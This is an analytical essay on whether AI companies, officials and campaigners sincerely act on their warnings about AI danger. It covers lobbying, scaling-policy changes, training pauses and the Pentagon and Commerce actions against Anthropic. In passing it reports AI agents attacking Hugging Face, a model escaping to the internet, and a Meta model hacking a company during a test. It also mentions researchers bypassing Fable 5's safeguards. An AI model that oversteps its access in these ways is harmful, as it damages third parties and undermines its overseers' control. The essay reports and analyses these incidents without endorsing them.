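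Altman changed course again after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), he called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt. By November he was proposing shared limits. Unlike his previous change, which fits a response to politics in Washington, this one fits a response to danger.

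Amodei's public statements have been more consistent, but what Anthropic published differs from what it circulated privately. In June 2026 and again in November, he asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Between those two requests, Anthropic showed Congress a much weaker draft bill, which leaked. Anthropic may have weakened the draft because it thought a Republican Congress would pass nothing stronger, but the public could not have known about the weaker version without the leak.

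Anthropic told investors about the danger before its listing, when it disclosed that AI was accelerating its research, but they may not have heard that its next model would be delayed. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, points out that Amodei revealed the delay less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" on the delay, which could mean before or after the first shares were sold.

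Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has supported international limits on AI, while Google's policy staff asked the Trump administration in 2025 to override state laws on frontier models. Hassabis does not run Google's lobbying, so the request is weak evidence about his sincerity, but it does mean that his warnings are a poor guide to what Google will ask for.

### Musk's signature and Musk's company

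Musk incorporated xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, about two weeks before he signed the pause letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute. He announced the company that July.

The six-month pause that Elon Musk supported would have held back OpenAI and Google. It would have barely affected his new company, xAI, which had no model and could have used the time to catch up.

Musk's defence is that he would stop AI if he could but does not think anyone can, so he would rather build it himself. He compared developing AI to "summoning the demon" in 2014, when he had no AI company. He also supported California's safety bill SB 1047 in August 2024, when xAI was training models large enough for the bill to affect it. Many people who signed the letter had no laboratory to protect, so doubts about Musk do not count against the proposal.

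xAI's conduct gives his defence little help. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024 it promised, along with other developers, to publish a safety framework. It produced a draft the next February, missed its own deadline in May 2025 for the final version and published that in August. In July 2025 it released its Grok 4 model without the usual report on safety tests, which drew public criticism from researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

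### Two Californian bills

SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety plans for models that cost more than $100 million to train and to keep the ability to shut those models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 a year later.

| Company | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Endorsed it |
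| OpenAI | Opposed it and preferred federal rules | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or European schemes instead |
| Google | Opposed it | No endorsement found |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called it a positive step once it was law |
| xAI | Musk supported it | No position found |

OpenAI's preference for federal rules was reasonable in itself and matched what Altman had asked for in 2023. But Congress had passed none in the fifteen months since, so in practice OpenAI was opposing the only binding safety bill with a good chance of becoming law. Two former employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote of Altman in a public letter that "when actual regulation is on the table, he opposes it".

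OpenAI's behaviour during the debate over SB 53 also drew criticism from inside the company. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin of Encode, which supported the bill, and brought a subpoena from OpenAI for his private messages about it. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, wrote publicly that this did not seem great. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk, who was suing the company, was behind its critics. But a company that wanted to be regulated would have had little reason to seek Calvin's messages with legislators, even if it suspected Musk's involvement.

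Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weaker evidence that it believes its own warnings than it seems, because the company already published most of what the law demands. Its position on SB 1047 went further against its own interests. Anthropic first asked legislators to remove a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to sue before a catastrophe had happened, and they largely agreed. It was then the only large established developer to write to the governor in favour of the bill, though it did not ask him to sign it.

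### Where the political money went

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of political committees with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favour light, national regulation of AI. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's legislature.

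The money was Brockman's own, not OpenAI's. But he also co-wrote the November 2026 essay that asks for shared limits on AI. He may have changed his mind after the events of the summer. If so, an obvious way to show it would be to stop paying for campaigns against politicians who propose binding rules.

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, the former congressman who urged Congress to listen before it was too late, so his appeal was not disinterested. A related committee spent about $450,000 supporting Bores. Within the year Anthropic was circulating a draft that would have overridden the law Bores was best known for.

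The *New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta had set aside $65 million to back state politicians friendly to the AI industry. This was consistent with Meta's earlier conduct. Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 elections, mostly to elect Trump, who then dismantled Biden's AI policy. But Musk had many other reasons to support Trump. There is no clear evidence that Google has a comparable campaign fund.

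Political gifts are better evidence than speeches because the recipients want particular laws, but they do not prove the donors' motives. Anthropic's gift supports rules that it could follow more easily than its rivals could, and Brockman's supports leaving OpenAI with fewer rules to follow.

### The promise to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was an attempt to bind the company in advance. It defined levels of AI capability and matched each to a set of safeguards. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

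In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard for its third level of safeguards so that the standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that level. Anthropic could argue that no company could yet meet the broader standard. But a standard gives outsiders little assurance if the company loosens it just before having to meet it.

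Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from 24 February 2026, removed the promise to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who wrote that the company was moving away from "tying [ourselves] to the mast". An executive told *Time* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Time* reported that Anthropic would now delay development only if it thought it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was significant. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

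Anthropic must have expected competition when it made its 2023 promise, since competition is the usual reason for making such a promise. A pledge that lapses because rivals are moving fast is gone when it would do the most good. The new reasoning can also be used indefinitely, because some rival will nearly always keep going.

On the other hand, Anthropic changed the policy openly and received some bad publicity for it. The new version drops a promise, but it also requires regular risk reports and sets out how outsiders are to review them. METR used evidence from those reports to criticise Anthropic's account of how fast its research was speeding up.

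OpenAI has also made its safeguards depend on what its rivals do. In April 2025 it changed its Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Anthropic's policy, to let it relax its requirements if another developer released a dangerous system without similar protections. Kanchwala reports in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that OpenAI began rewriting the framework again in August 2026, after tests suggested that its Astra model might have reached the "critical" level for cyberattacks. OpenAI stopped some of its training at the same time, so it was not simply trying to let the model proceed, even though rewriting a rule just as a model may have triggered it looks bad.

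Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but published its first safety report on the model only some weeks later. Sixty British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul promises. In its February 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop developing any system whose catastrophic risks it could not reduce. As written, that promise was as strong as Anthropic's original pledge. That July, Meta refused to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which fits what Musk says he fears because that chapter deals with catastrophic risks.

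### Voluntary rules as a way to avoid binding ones

On 29 September 2026 the leading developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to "self-police", in VandeHei and Allen's words. Amodei welcomed the accord for recommending embedded evaluators across the industry. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

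Signing the accord is weak evidence of what a company believes. Meta and Anthropic both signed it, although they disagree about almost everything else in AI policy. Signatories face no legal penalty for doing less than they promised, and some may have hoped that the accord would make a law unnecessary.

Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, explain how safety work could have that effect. They build on the legal scholar Tim Wu, who observed in 2003 that programmers can reduce the burden of a law in two ways. They can design software to fall outside it, as file-sharing services tried to do with copyright, or they can try to change it. Wu thought of change mainly as lobbying, but Yew and Judge argue that safety techniques can now serve some of the same purpose.

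Yew and Judge's best example is the testing of models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises of the form "if a model can do this, we will add that safeguard", but describe the science of testing as too young for strict laws. In its 2024 response to SB 1047, Anthropic cited the immaturity of the field as "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early", and OpenAI had made a similar argument to the US government in 2023. The companies then fund research to improve the tests, which makes the voluntary system look more scientific and delays legislation a little longer. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters deliberately burn a strip of land to deprive a larger fire of fuel.

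One example concerns privacy rather than catastrophic risk. While legislators were drafting the EU's AI Act, Google recommended techniques that let a company train models without exposing personal data. Privacy is a good reason to use these techniques, but Google added that they would make it hard to give regulators direct access to datasets.

Yew and Judge write that calling an argument pretextual can depend on the speaker's intentions, and they mostly study effects instead. They do not claim that the techniques fail to protect people or that the companies use them in bad faith, and they do not measure whether the techniques weakened any law. Later events also complicate their argument. GovAI notes that the companies' voluntary frameworks became a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. If the frameworks were meant to prevent legislation, they failed. They may still have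 shaped those laws, since a legislature that copies a company's framework is likely to require what the company already does.

Amodei's later position also differs from the one that Yew and Judge describe. In November 2026, two months after the accord, he wrote that the only way to make every developer comply was to "mandate it in law". Someone who wanted voluntary rules as a way to avoid public accountability would have praised the accord without calling for a law.

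### What the training delays cost

Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, doubted an earlier Anthropic proposal for a global way to slow AI. "I don't think it's a genuine call to slow down," he told Scientific American (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*), adding that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, seemed to want to keep going at full speed. Two companies have since slowed some of their work, which raises the question of how much they gave up.

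OpenAI was the first developer to slow down. On 18 August 2026, a month after the attack on Hugging Face, it announced that it had temporarily paused some reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards success. Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026).

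Outsiders had trouble finding out what OpenAI had paused. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* describes a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the models closest to release, with the largest planned run still on hold and smaller runs and tests continuing. But Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) describes a two-week halt to testing. OpenAI did not answer Reuters' question about when the slowdown began.

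OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model briefly reached the internet through a badly configured system. It resumed on 1 October with internet access blocked during frontier training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. KSL dates the incident to 2 September and other reports to 20 September, so the pause lasted either about four weeks or less than two. Three weeks after training resumed, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. OpenAI also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

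These pauses are evidence that OpenAI is willing to slow down, but weaker evidence that it fears a catastrophe. Almost any business would stop to repair its equipment after its product had broken into another company, and it might do so only to avoid lawsuits.

Anthropic's delay had no such trigger. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. Anthropic wanted the time to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months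 apart.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of one training run will probably delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the postponement and found a median delay of only two to three days, or about 6 per cent of the 42 days. The researchers think this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic has not stopped its research, so its staff can keep finding better methods in the meantime and use them in January.

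The forecasters expect more from Anthropic's experimental rule of waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. If Anthropic kept the rule while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland estimates that the rule would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. The group wants a much longer pause and may be inclined to find Anthropic's measures inadequate. Its estimates also depend on a model of a process that nobody has observed.

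The delay's small benefit to the public does not make it insincere, because the evidence of sincerity is what Anthropic gave up. But Anthropic may have given up little too. If its research continued almost as fast as before, its lead over OpenAI also shrank by much less than six weeks, and the delay was a smaller sacrifice than it sounds.

The pause might not have been a sacrifice. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining another model and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an insider would expose a pause that was mostly for show. METR's embedded staff could settle the question by comparing the training schedule from before the decision with how Anthropic then used its computers.

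Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. This was a more obvious commercial sacrifice, because an unreleased model earns little. However, the company still sells its existing models, and a release that went wrong so soon after its listing could have been very expensive.

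Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a nonprofit on AI standards, told Fortune (2026) in early September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not just "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Neither company's delay met that standard, since each chose what to stop, when to stop and when to restart. Anthropic has promised a policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Its own delay is due to end at about the same time.

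Reports of these pauses describe no comparable pauses at Google, Meta or xAI. OpenAI's representatives told reporters they had discussed pausing with Google, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Either the discussion or the disclosure would have been a natural occasion to announce a delay.

### The people who left

Employees have given up a larger share of what they had than their employers have. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in April 2024 after losing confidence that it would act responsibly as AI approached human abilities. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he believed refusing would cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. After a public outcry, OpenAI let him keep the shares.

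Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, resigned the next month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, had left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, though he said Google had acted responsibly.

Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, announced his resignation in September 2026 and called for a pause, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was behaving responsibly. According to ABC News, the companies used the attention to promote their own safety work and present themselves as careful leaders just before they sold shares. Other employees who share some of his fears have not resigned. VandeHei and Allen mention an earlier Axios report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think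 their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones.

The resignations are good evidence that people inside these companies believe the danger is real, which makes it hard to argue that the warnings are marketing. They are also evidence against the employers, because the people who left had seen how their companies behaved and judged it inadequate. Those who stayed may know just as much and disagree. No such resignation from Meta or xAI has become as well known, though in Meta's case this may be because people who fear catastrophe never applied there.

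### Fears older than the products

Several founders warned that AI could be catastrophic before they had a commercial model to protect from competitors. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, called AI his "number 1 risk for this century" in a 2011 interview, three years before Google bought the company. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Amodei co-wrote a research paper on AI accidents in 2016.

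Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public a private email from May 2015 in which Altman told him that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, Altman wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He promised that the new organisation would support all regulation. The email is better evidence of his beliefs than a speech, because he did not expect the public to read it, but he was writing to a rich man who already feared AI and might pay for the project.

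The email also contains the reasoning that critics distrust, in which Altman starts from the danger of AI and concludes that he should build it. About a month after his blog post, he had written that ideal regulation would "slow down the bad guys and speed up the good guys", and he presumably counted himself among the good guys. Fear of AI has led to the founding of at least three of the companies now racing to build it. Musk helped found OpenAI because he distrusted Google. Amodei and his colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic because they disagreed with OpenAI's direction. Musk then founded xAI because he distrusted all three.

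A commenter on StanislavKrym's post illustrates the sincere version of this reasoning with numbers. Suppose Amodei sees an 80 per cent chance that things go well if Anthropic leads and a 60 per cent chance if somebody else does. Stopping alone would lower humanity's chances by 20 percentage points, so he should carry on while asking everyone to slow down together, which matches what Anthropic has done.

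The argument depends on the 80 per cent figure, and Amodei benefits if that figure is high. If Anthropic's true chance were also 60 per cent, the world would gain nothing from its lead and might lose something from the extra competition. Hassabis, Altman and Musk need a similar belief about their own companies to justify what they are doing. At most one of the four can be running the safest company, so if each believes that he is, at least three are wrong in their own favour, though all four may be sincere.

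The founders' early fears do little to rule out motivated reasoning, because their companies, fortunes and places in history came to depend on a particular response to the danger.

Overall, Anthropic behaves most like a company that believes its warnings, though its sacrifices are smaller than they sound and what it drafted in private was weaker than its public essays. OpenAI's requests changed more with the political climate, at least until its own accidents in 2026. Google's conduct reveals little about what Hassabis believes. Musk's fear of AI is long-standing and probably sincere, but it has led to few limits on xAI. Meta has mostly done what it said it would do.

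| Company | Evidence that it acts on the danger | Evidence that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Qualified support for SB 1047; delayed a model without an accident; paused general releases; asks for binding law | Dropped its promise to pause; leaked draft weaker than its public position; delay gains only days by Lifland's estimate |
| OpenAI | Two training pauses in 2026; Altman's fears predate the company | Opposed SB 1047; Altman called prior approval "disastrous"; its president funds opponents of strict rules |
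| Google | DeepMind's founders warned early; signed the EU code | Opposed SB 1047; late safety report in 2025; no training delay found |
| Meta | Promised in 2025 to stop work on systems too dangerous to make safe | Refused the EU code; large spending against strict rules; no training delay found. It has issued few catastrophe warnings to live up to |
| xAI | Musk warned from 2014 and backed SB 1047; signed the EU code's safety chapter | Founded about two weeks before Musk signed the pause letter; late safety framework; no training delay found |

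## Do governments and critics make strategic urgency claims too?

Governments can also cite a danger as a pretext, and they have more power to act on it than companies do. In 2026 the Trump administration twice invoked national security against Anthropic, and a federal judge found that the first time, it did so to punish the company for criticism. Investors who dismiss AI risk and campaigners who warn of it have interests too, so the tests for developers should apply to all of them.

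### Why the Pentagon called Anthropic a security risk

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The company's terms allowed uses including offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision. The Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, did not at first treat these limits as a danger. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

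That autumn, officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that surveillance law had been written without AI in mind. On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he would designate it a supply chain risk, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He also raised the possibility of invoking the Defense Production Act, which would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and forced it to supply Claude without the limits.

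Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next afternoon, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. Congress created this power mainly to counter foreign spies, terrorists and other saboteurs, and the government had never used it against an American company.

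Emil Michael, the under secretary who had led the negotiations, gave the official reason in a four-page memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation if it thought someone had crossed its limits. He also said the company wanted to approve operational decisions. Michael later explained that Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if the military needed an exception.

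This concern was reasonable, because an army cannot stop mid-battle to call a supplier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, likewise argues in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, that a company can refuse the Pentagon's business but creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. That is a good reason to buy from another supplier, but the government also wanted to exclude Anthropic immediately, without first telling the company what evidence it had or hearing its answer.

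### The judge's reasoning on motive

On 26 March Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction suspending the measures while the case continued. She wrote that the record strongly suggested that the reasons for the designation "were pretextual" and that the real motive was unlawful retaliation (Breaking Defense, 2026). She said the Pentagon was free to stop using Claude but had gone much further.

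*Anthropic vs. DoW preliminary injunction ruling*, a LessWrong user's repost of the full text, shows how Lin inferred the motive. Officials had practically stated it when Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and when Michael's memo cited the company's "hostile manner through the press" as one reason the risk had grown. The timing was also suspicious, because Hegseth announced his conclusion on 27 February but all the documents supporting it dated from 2 and 3 March.

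The government's other actions did not fit a fear of sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare the same company essential to national security three days before he called it a threat. On 4 March, the day after the formal determination, Michael sent Amodei a friendly email about the contract, saying "I think we are very close here". The remedy was also far too broad, since Trump's order would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design a website.

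Lin separately rejected the claim of urgency. The government argued that it could hear Anthropic's objections after acting, but she found no evidence of an emergency. Hegseth had set the only deadline. The Pentagon had worked under the disputed terms for more than a year and planned to take six months to remove Claude.

The government replied that it would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish Anthropic for speaking. Lin thought the government was doing both, seeking a deal in private while making an example of the company in public. Hegseth's threats may instead have been mostly a way to get better contract terms. In that case, the fear of sabotage would still have been a pretext, but more for hard bargaining than for revenge.

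By Lin's final ruling on 27 August, the government had largely abandoned the memo's main argument. It no longer claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude once the Pentagon had installed it, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people cannot fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that the Pentagon did not trust the company. Lin noted that officials had since discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos. She ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims and, as CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reported, permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

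### A second court disagreed

Hegseth had issued a parallel designation under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Companies must challenge designations under that law in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court declined to suspend the designation. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* quotes the court, which weighed a financial risk to one company against judges managing the military's AI supply "during an active military conflict".

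On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for its conclusion, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The majority read the 2018 law as covering suppliers who restrict how a system works, even openly and with good intentions. On this reading, whether the law applies depends on "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, fears that the Pentagon could use this reading against any supplier whose contract terms it dislikes.

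Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026)). The two laws define a supply chain risk differently, which explains part of the conflict with Lin's ruling. But the majority also rejected Anthropic's claims about free speech and a fair hearing, so the courts disagreed about more than definitions. Politics may have played a part, since Biden appointed Lin and Trump appointed both judges in the majority, although Henderson, who dissented, is also a Republican appointee.

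Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expected the court to grant the petition because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The government had separately appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

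The evidence of pretext is strongest for the government-wide ban and for Hegseth's order to military suppliers, which the government conceded had no basis in law. It is weaker for the Pentagon's decision to remove Claude from its own systems, because an official could have been sincerely worried about the contract terms, though that official would still have had time to hear from Anthropic first.

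### Claude Fable 5 goes offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the Commerce Department issued an export-control directive restricting foreign nationals' access to that model and the related Claude Mythos 5. As Mowshowitz's *American Government Takes Down Claude* records, the policy analyst Dean Ball pointed out that the reported terms would include foreigners living in the United States, so users might have to prove their citizenship. The terms would also have kept some Anthropic employees from using the company's models. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, according to Steptoe's *The AI in Your Practice Can Vanish by Government Order*.

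Officials cited national security after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. But less capable models, including Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when Anthropic tested them, according to a statement in The Algorithmic Bridge's *Fable Is Back*. eWeek's *Fable 5 Shutdown Sparks Clash Between Anthropic, Washington, and Cybersecurity Experts* (2026) reported that dozens of cybersecurity leaders also questioned the government's concerns.

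The shutdown lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July (*Fable's Return and Fallout*). It added safeguards that for a time sent some routine coding and debugging to a weaker model, and it promised to keep working with the government on future releases. *Fable 6*, a post on LessWrong, mocks this compromise because the Amazon researchers' method was essentially to ask the model to fix some code, which is ordinary debugging.

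The Electronic Frontier Foundation, or EFF, which campaigns for civil liberties online, responded that June with an article titled "AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory". It objected that the government had restricted one company's models while other companies with similar ones had only a voluntary scheme. Trump had created that scheme just ten days before the directive. EFF accepted that the dangers of AI hacking might justify some regulation, but wanted rules that responded to real risks, burdened people no more than necessary and applied evenly. It also argued that software is a form of speech, as it had in the 1990s when it fought export controls on encryption. (EFF calls the measure an executive order, though it came from the Commerce Department.)

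The directive was poorly matched to the threat. It barred British hospitals from using Fable 5 while still allowing American criminals to use it, and foreign attackers still had other models that could find the same flaws. But this case offers weaker evidence of a hidden motive than the Pentagon case. Officials had a specific security report, the restriction ended fairly soon, and no published memo shows officials complaining about Anthropic's attitude. They may simply have panicked when they saw safeguards fail. EFF itself left open whether the controls were a punishment or a misguided security measure.

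Anthropic had also made the government's case easier. It had said that Mythos was too dangerous for general release, and in June Amodei was asking for officials to have the power to block models. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* criticises both the company and the government because each had shown that it could cut people off from AI. Amodei can still argue that a power with published criteria and outside testers differs from a sudden order about one company. The Fable 5 episode is a good argument for writing those criteria into law.

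### "Hoax" and "Doomer Industrial Complex"

President Trump has called the danger from AI a "hoax", and Sacks has called the people who warn about it a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Sacks's phrase echoes President Eisenhower, who warned in 1961 about a "military-industrial complex" after years of dealing with the missile gap scare. Sacks is right that a few rich donors support many of the groups he means, but those groups sell very little, unlike the weapons companies that worried Eisenhower.

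Trump's claim is hard to reconcile with his administration's actions. It cut off foreign users' access to Fable 5 because of the model's hacking ability, and Trump signed an order asking companies to submit new models for assessment. He could reply that hacking is a real danger and human extinction is not, but the word "hoax" doesn't distinguish between the two.

Sacks has given more of an argument. In August 2025 he wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong", because no leading company was pulling far ahead of the others. The companies were still fairly close in late 2026. But the doomers had also expected AI to speed up its own development, and METR found evidence of that at Anthropic. Sacks's call in September for the two companies to slow down, and his support for product liability, suggest he does not think the danger is entirely invented.

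People who dismiss the danger often have money in AI. The *New York Times* reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. He had waivers from government ethics rules. He denied any conflict of interest and said his public service had cost him money. Andreessen's investments in AI start-ups give him a similar interest. Trump's eldest son is a partner in 1789 Capital, an investment firm with a stake in Musk's xAI.

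None of this proves they are lying. LeCun, the former Meta scientist, co-wrote an article in 2019 called "Don't Fear the Terminator", long before he founded his own AI company. He worked for Facebook at the time, but his view has been as steady as Amodei's. Some sceptics have little financial reason to play down the danger. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that superintelligence is near and have criticised AI companies for years.

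An accusation of pretext can also be a way to avoid oversight. Suppose a company asks for independent tests of its own models and its competitors', and an investor replies that the company just wants to crush start-ups. If legislators believe the investor, they may drop the idea without asking whether the tests would work, whether start-ups would be exempt, or what the investor would do instead. The accusation is easy to make because nobody can see the company's motive and prove the investor wrong.

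Hegseth used the same tactic when he said Anthropic's "true objective" was to "seize veto power" over military operations. This shifted attention from what the Pentagon wanted to do with Claude to the company's alleged motives. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought control over operations beyond its two usage limits.

Much the same tests that distinguish honest companies from strategic ones also apply to their accusers. An accusation deserves more attention if the accuser cites documents or contradictions, discloses any investments, and suggests another way to hold the company accountable. Using the word "hoax" meets none of these conditions. Sacks meets the third by suggesting liability, and his complaint about fixed costs deserved an answer regardless of his investments.

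### Who pays the campaigners?

Much of the money for AI safety groups comes from people who made fortunes in technology. Coefficient Giving mainly distributes the wealth of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, is another large donor. Both men invested early in Anthropic, though Moskovitz has said he moved his stake into a nonprofit. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and some of that may go to safety groups.

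These groups could therefore come to depend on the share price of a company they ought to be watching. This worries me more than the idea that they invent dangers to attract donations. A group in that position might warn loudly about AI in general but hesitate to criticise Anthropic. So far many have not hesitated. AI safety advocates were among the harshest critics of Anthropic's leaked bill.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, is less dependent on AI companies. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave it tokens worth hundreds of millions of dollars. It can campaign for years without needing anyone's approval, which protects it from commercial pressure but also means few people could stop it if it were wrong.

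Groups that focus on present harms have usually had less money. The Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded after Google forced her out, started in 2021 with $3.7 million from foundations. The gap may narrow, because in October 2025 ten foundations, including Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla, promised $500 million over five years for work on AI that serves people. Mozilla gets most of its income from Google, so this side of the debate also has some ties to the industry.

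Urgency also gets both sides attention. In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna published *The AI Con*. Each book would have sold fewer copies with a calmer title. Urgency brings invitations to testify and meetings with ministers, and it makes people feel that their work matters.

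Critics of the companies make urgency claims too. Birhane and colleagues, who counted signs of regulatory capture in news articles, want people to treat capture "as an emergency". Birhane's laboratory in Dublin opened in 2024 with foundation grants to study AI accountability, so it could benefit if funders agreed that capture is an emergency. Their count of articles cannot show that capture is getting worse, which an emergency seems to require. But they want officials and companies to face more scrutiny and ask for no secrecy or special powers for themselves, and other researchers can check and dispute their work.

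The table applies the seven tests to all three groups.

| Test | The administration's action against Anthropic | Trump and Sacks on AI danger | Campaigners and researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
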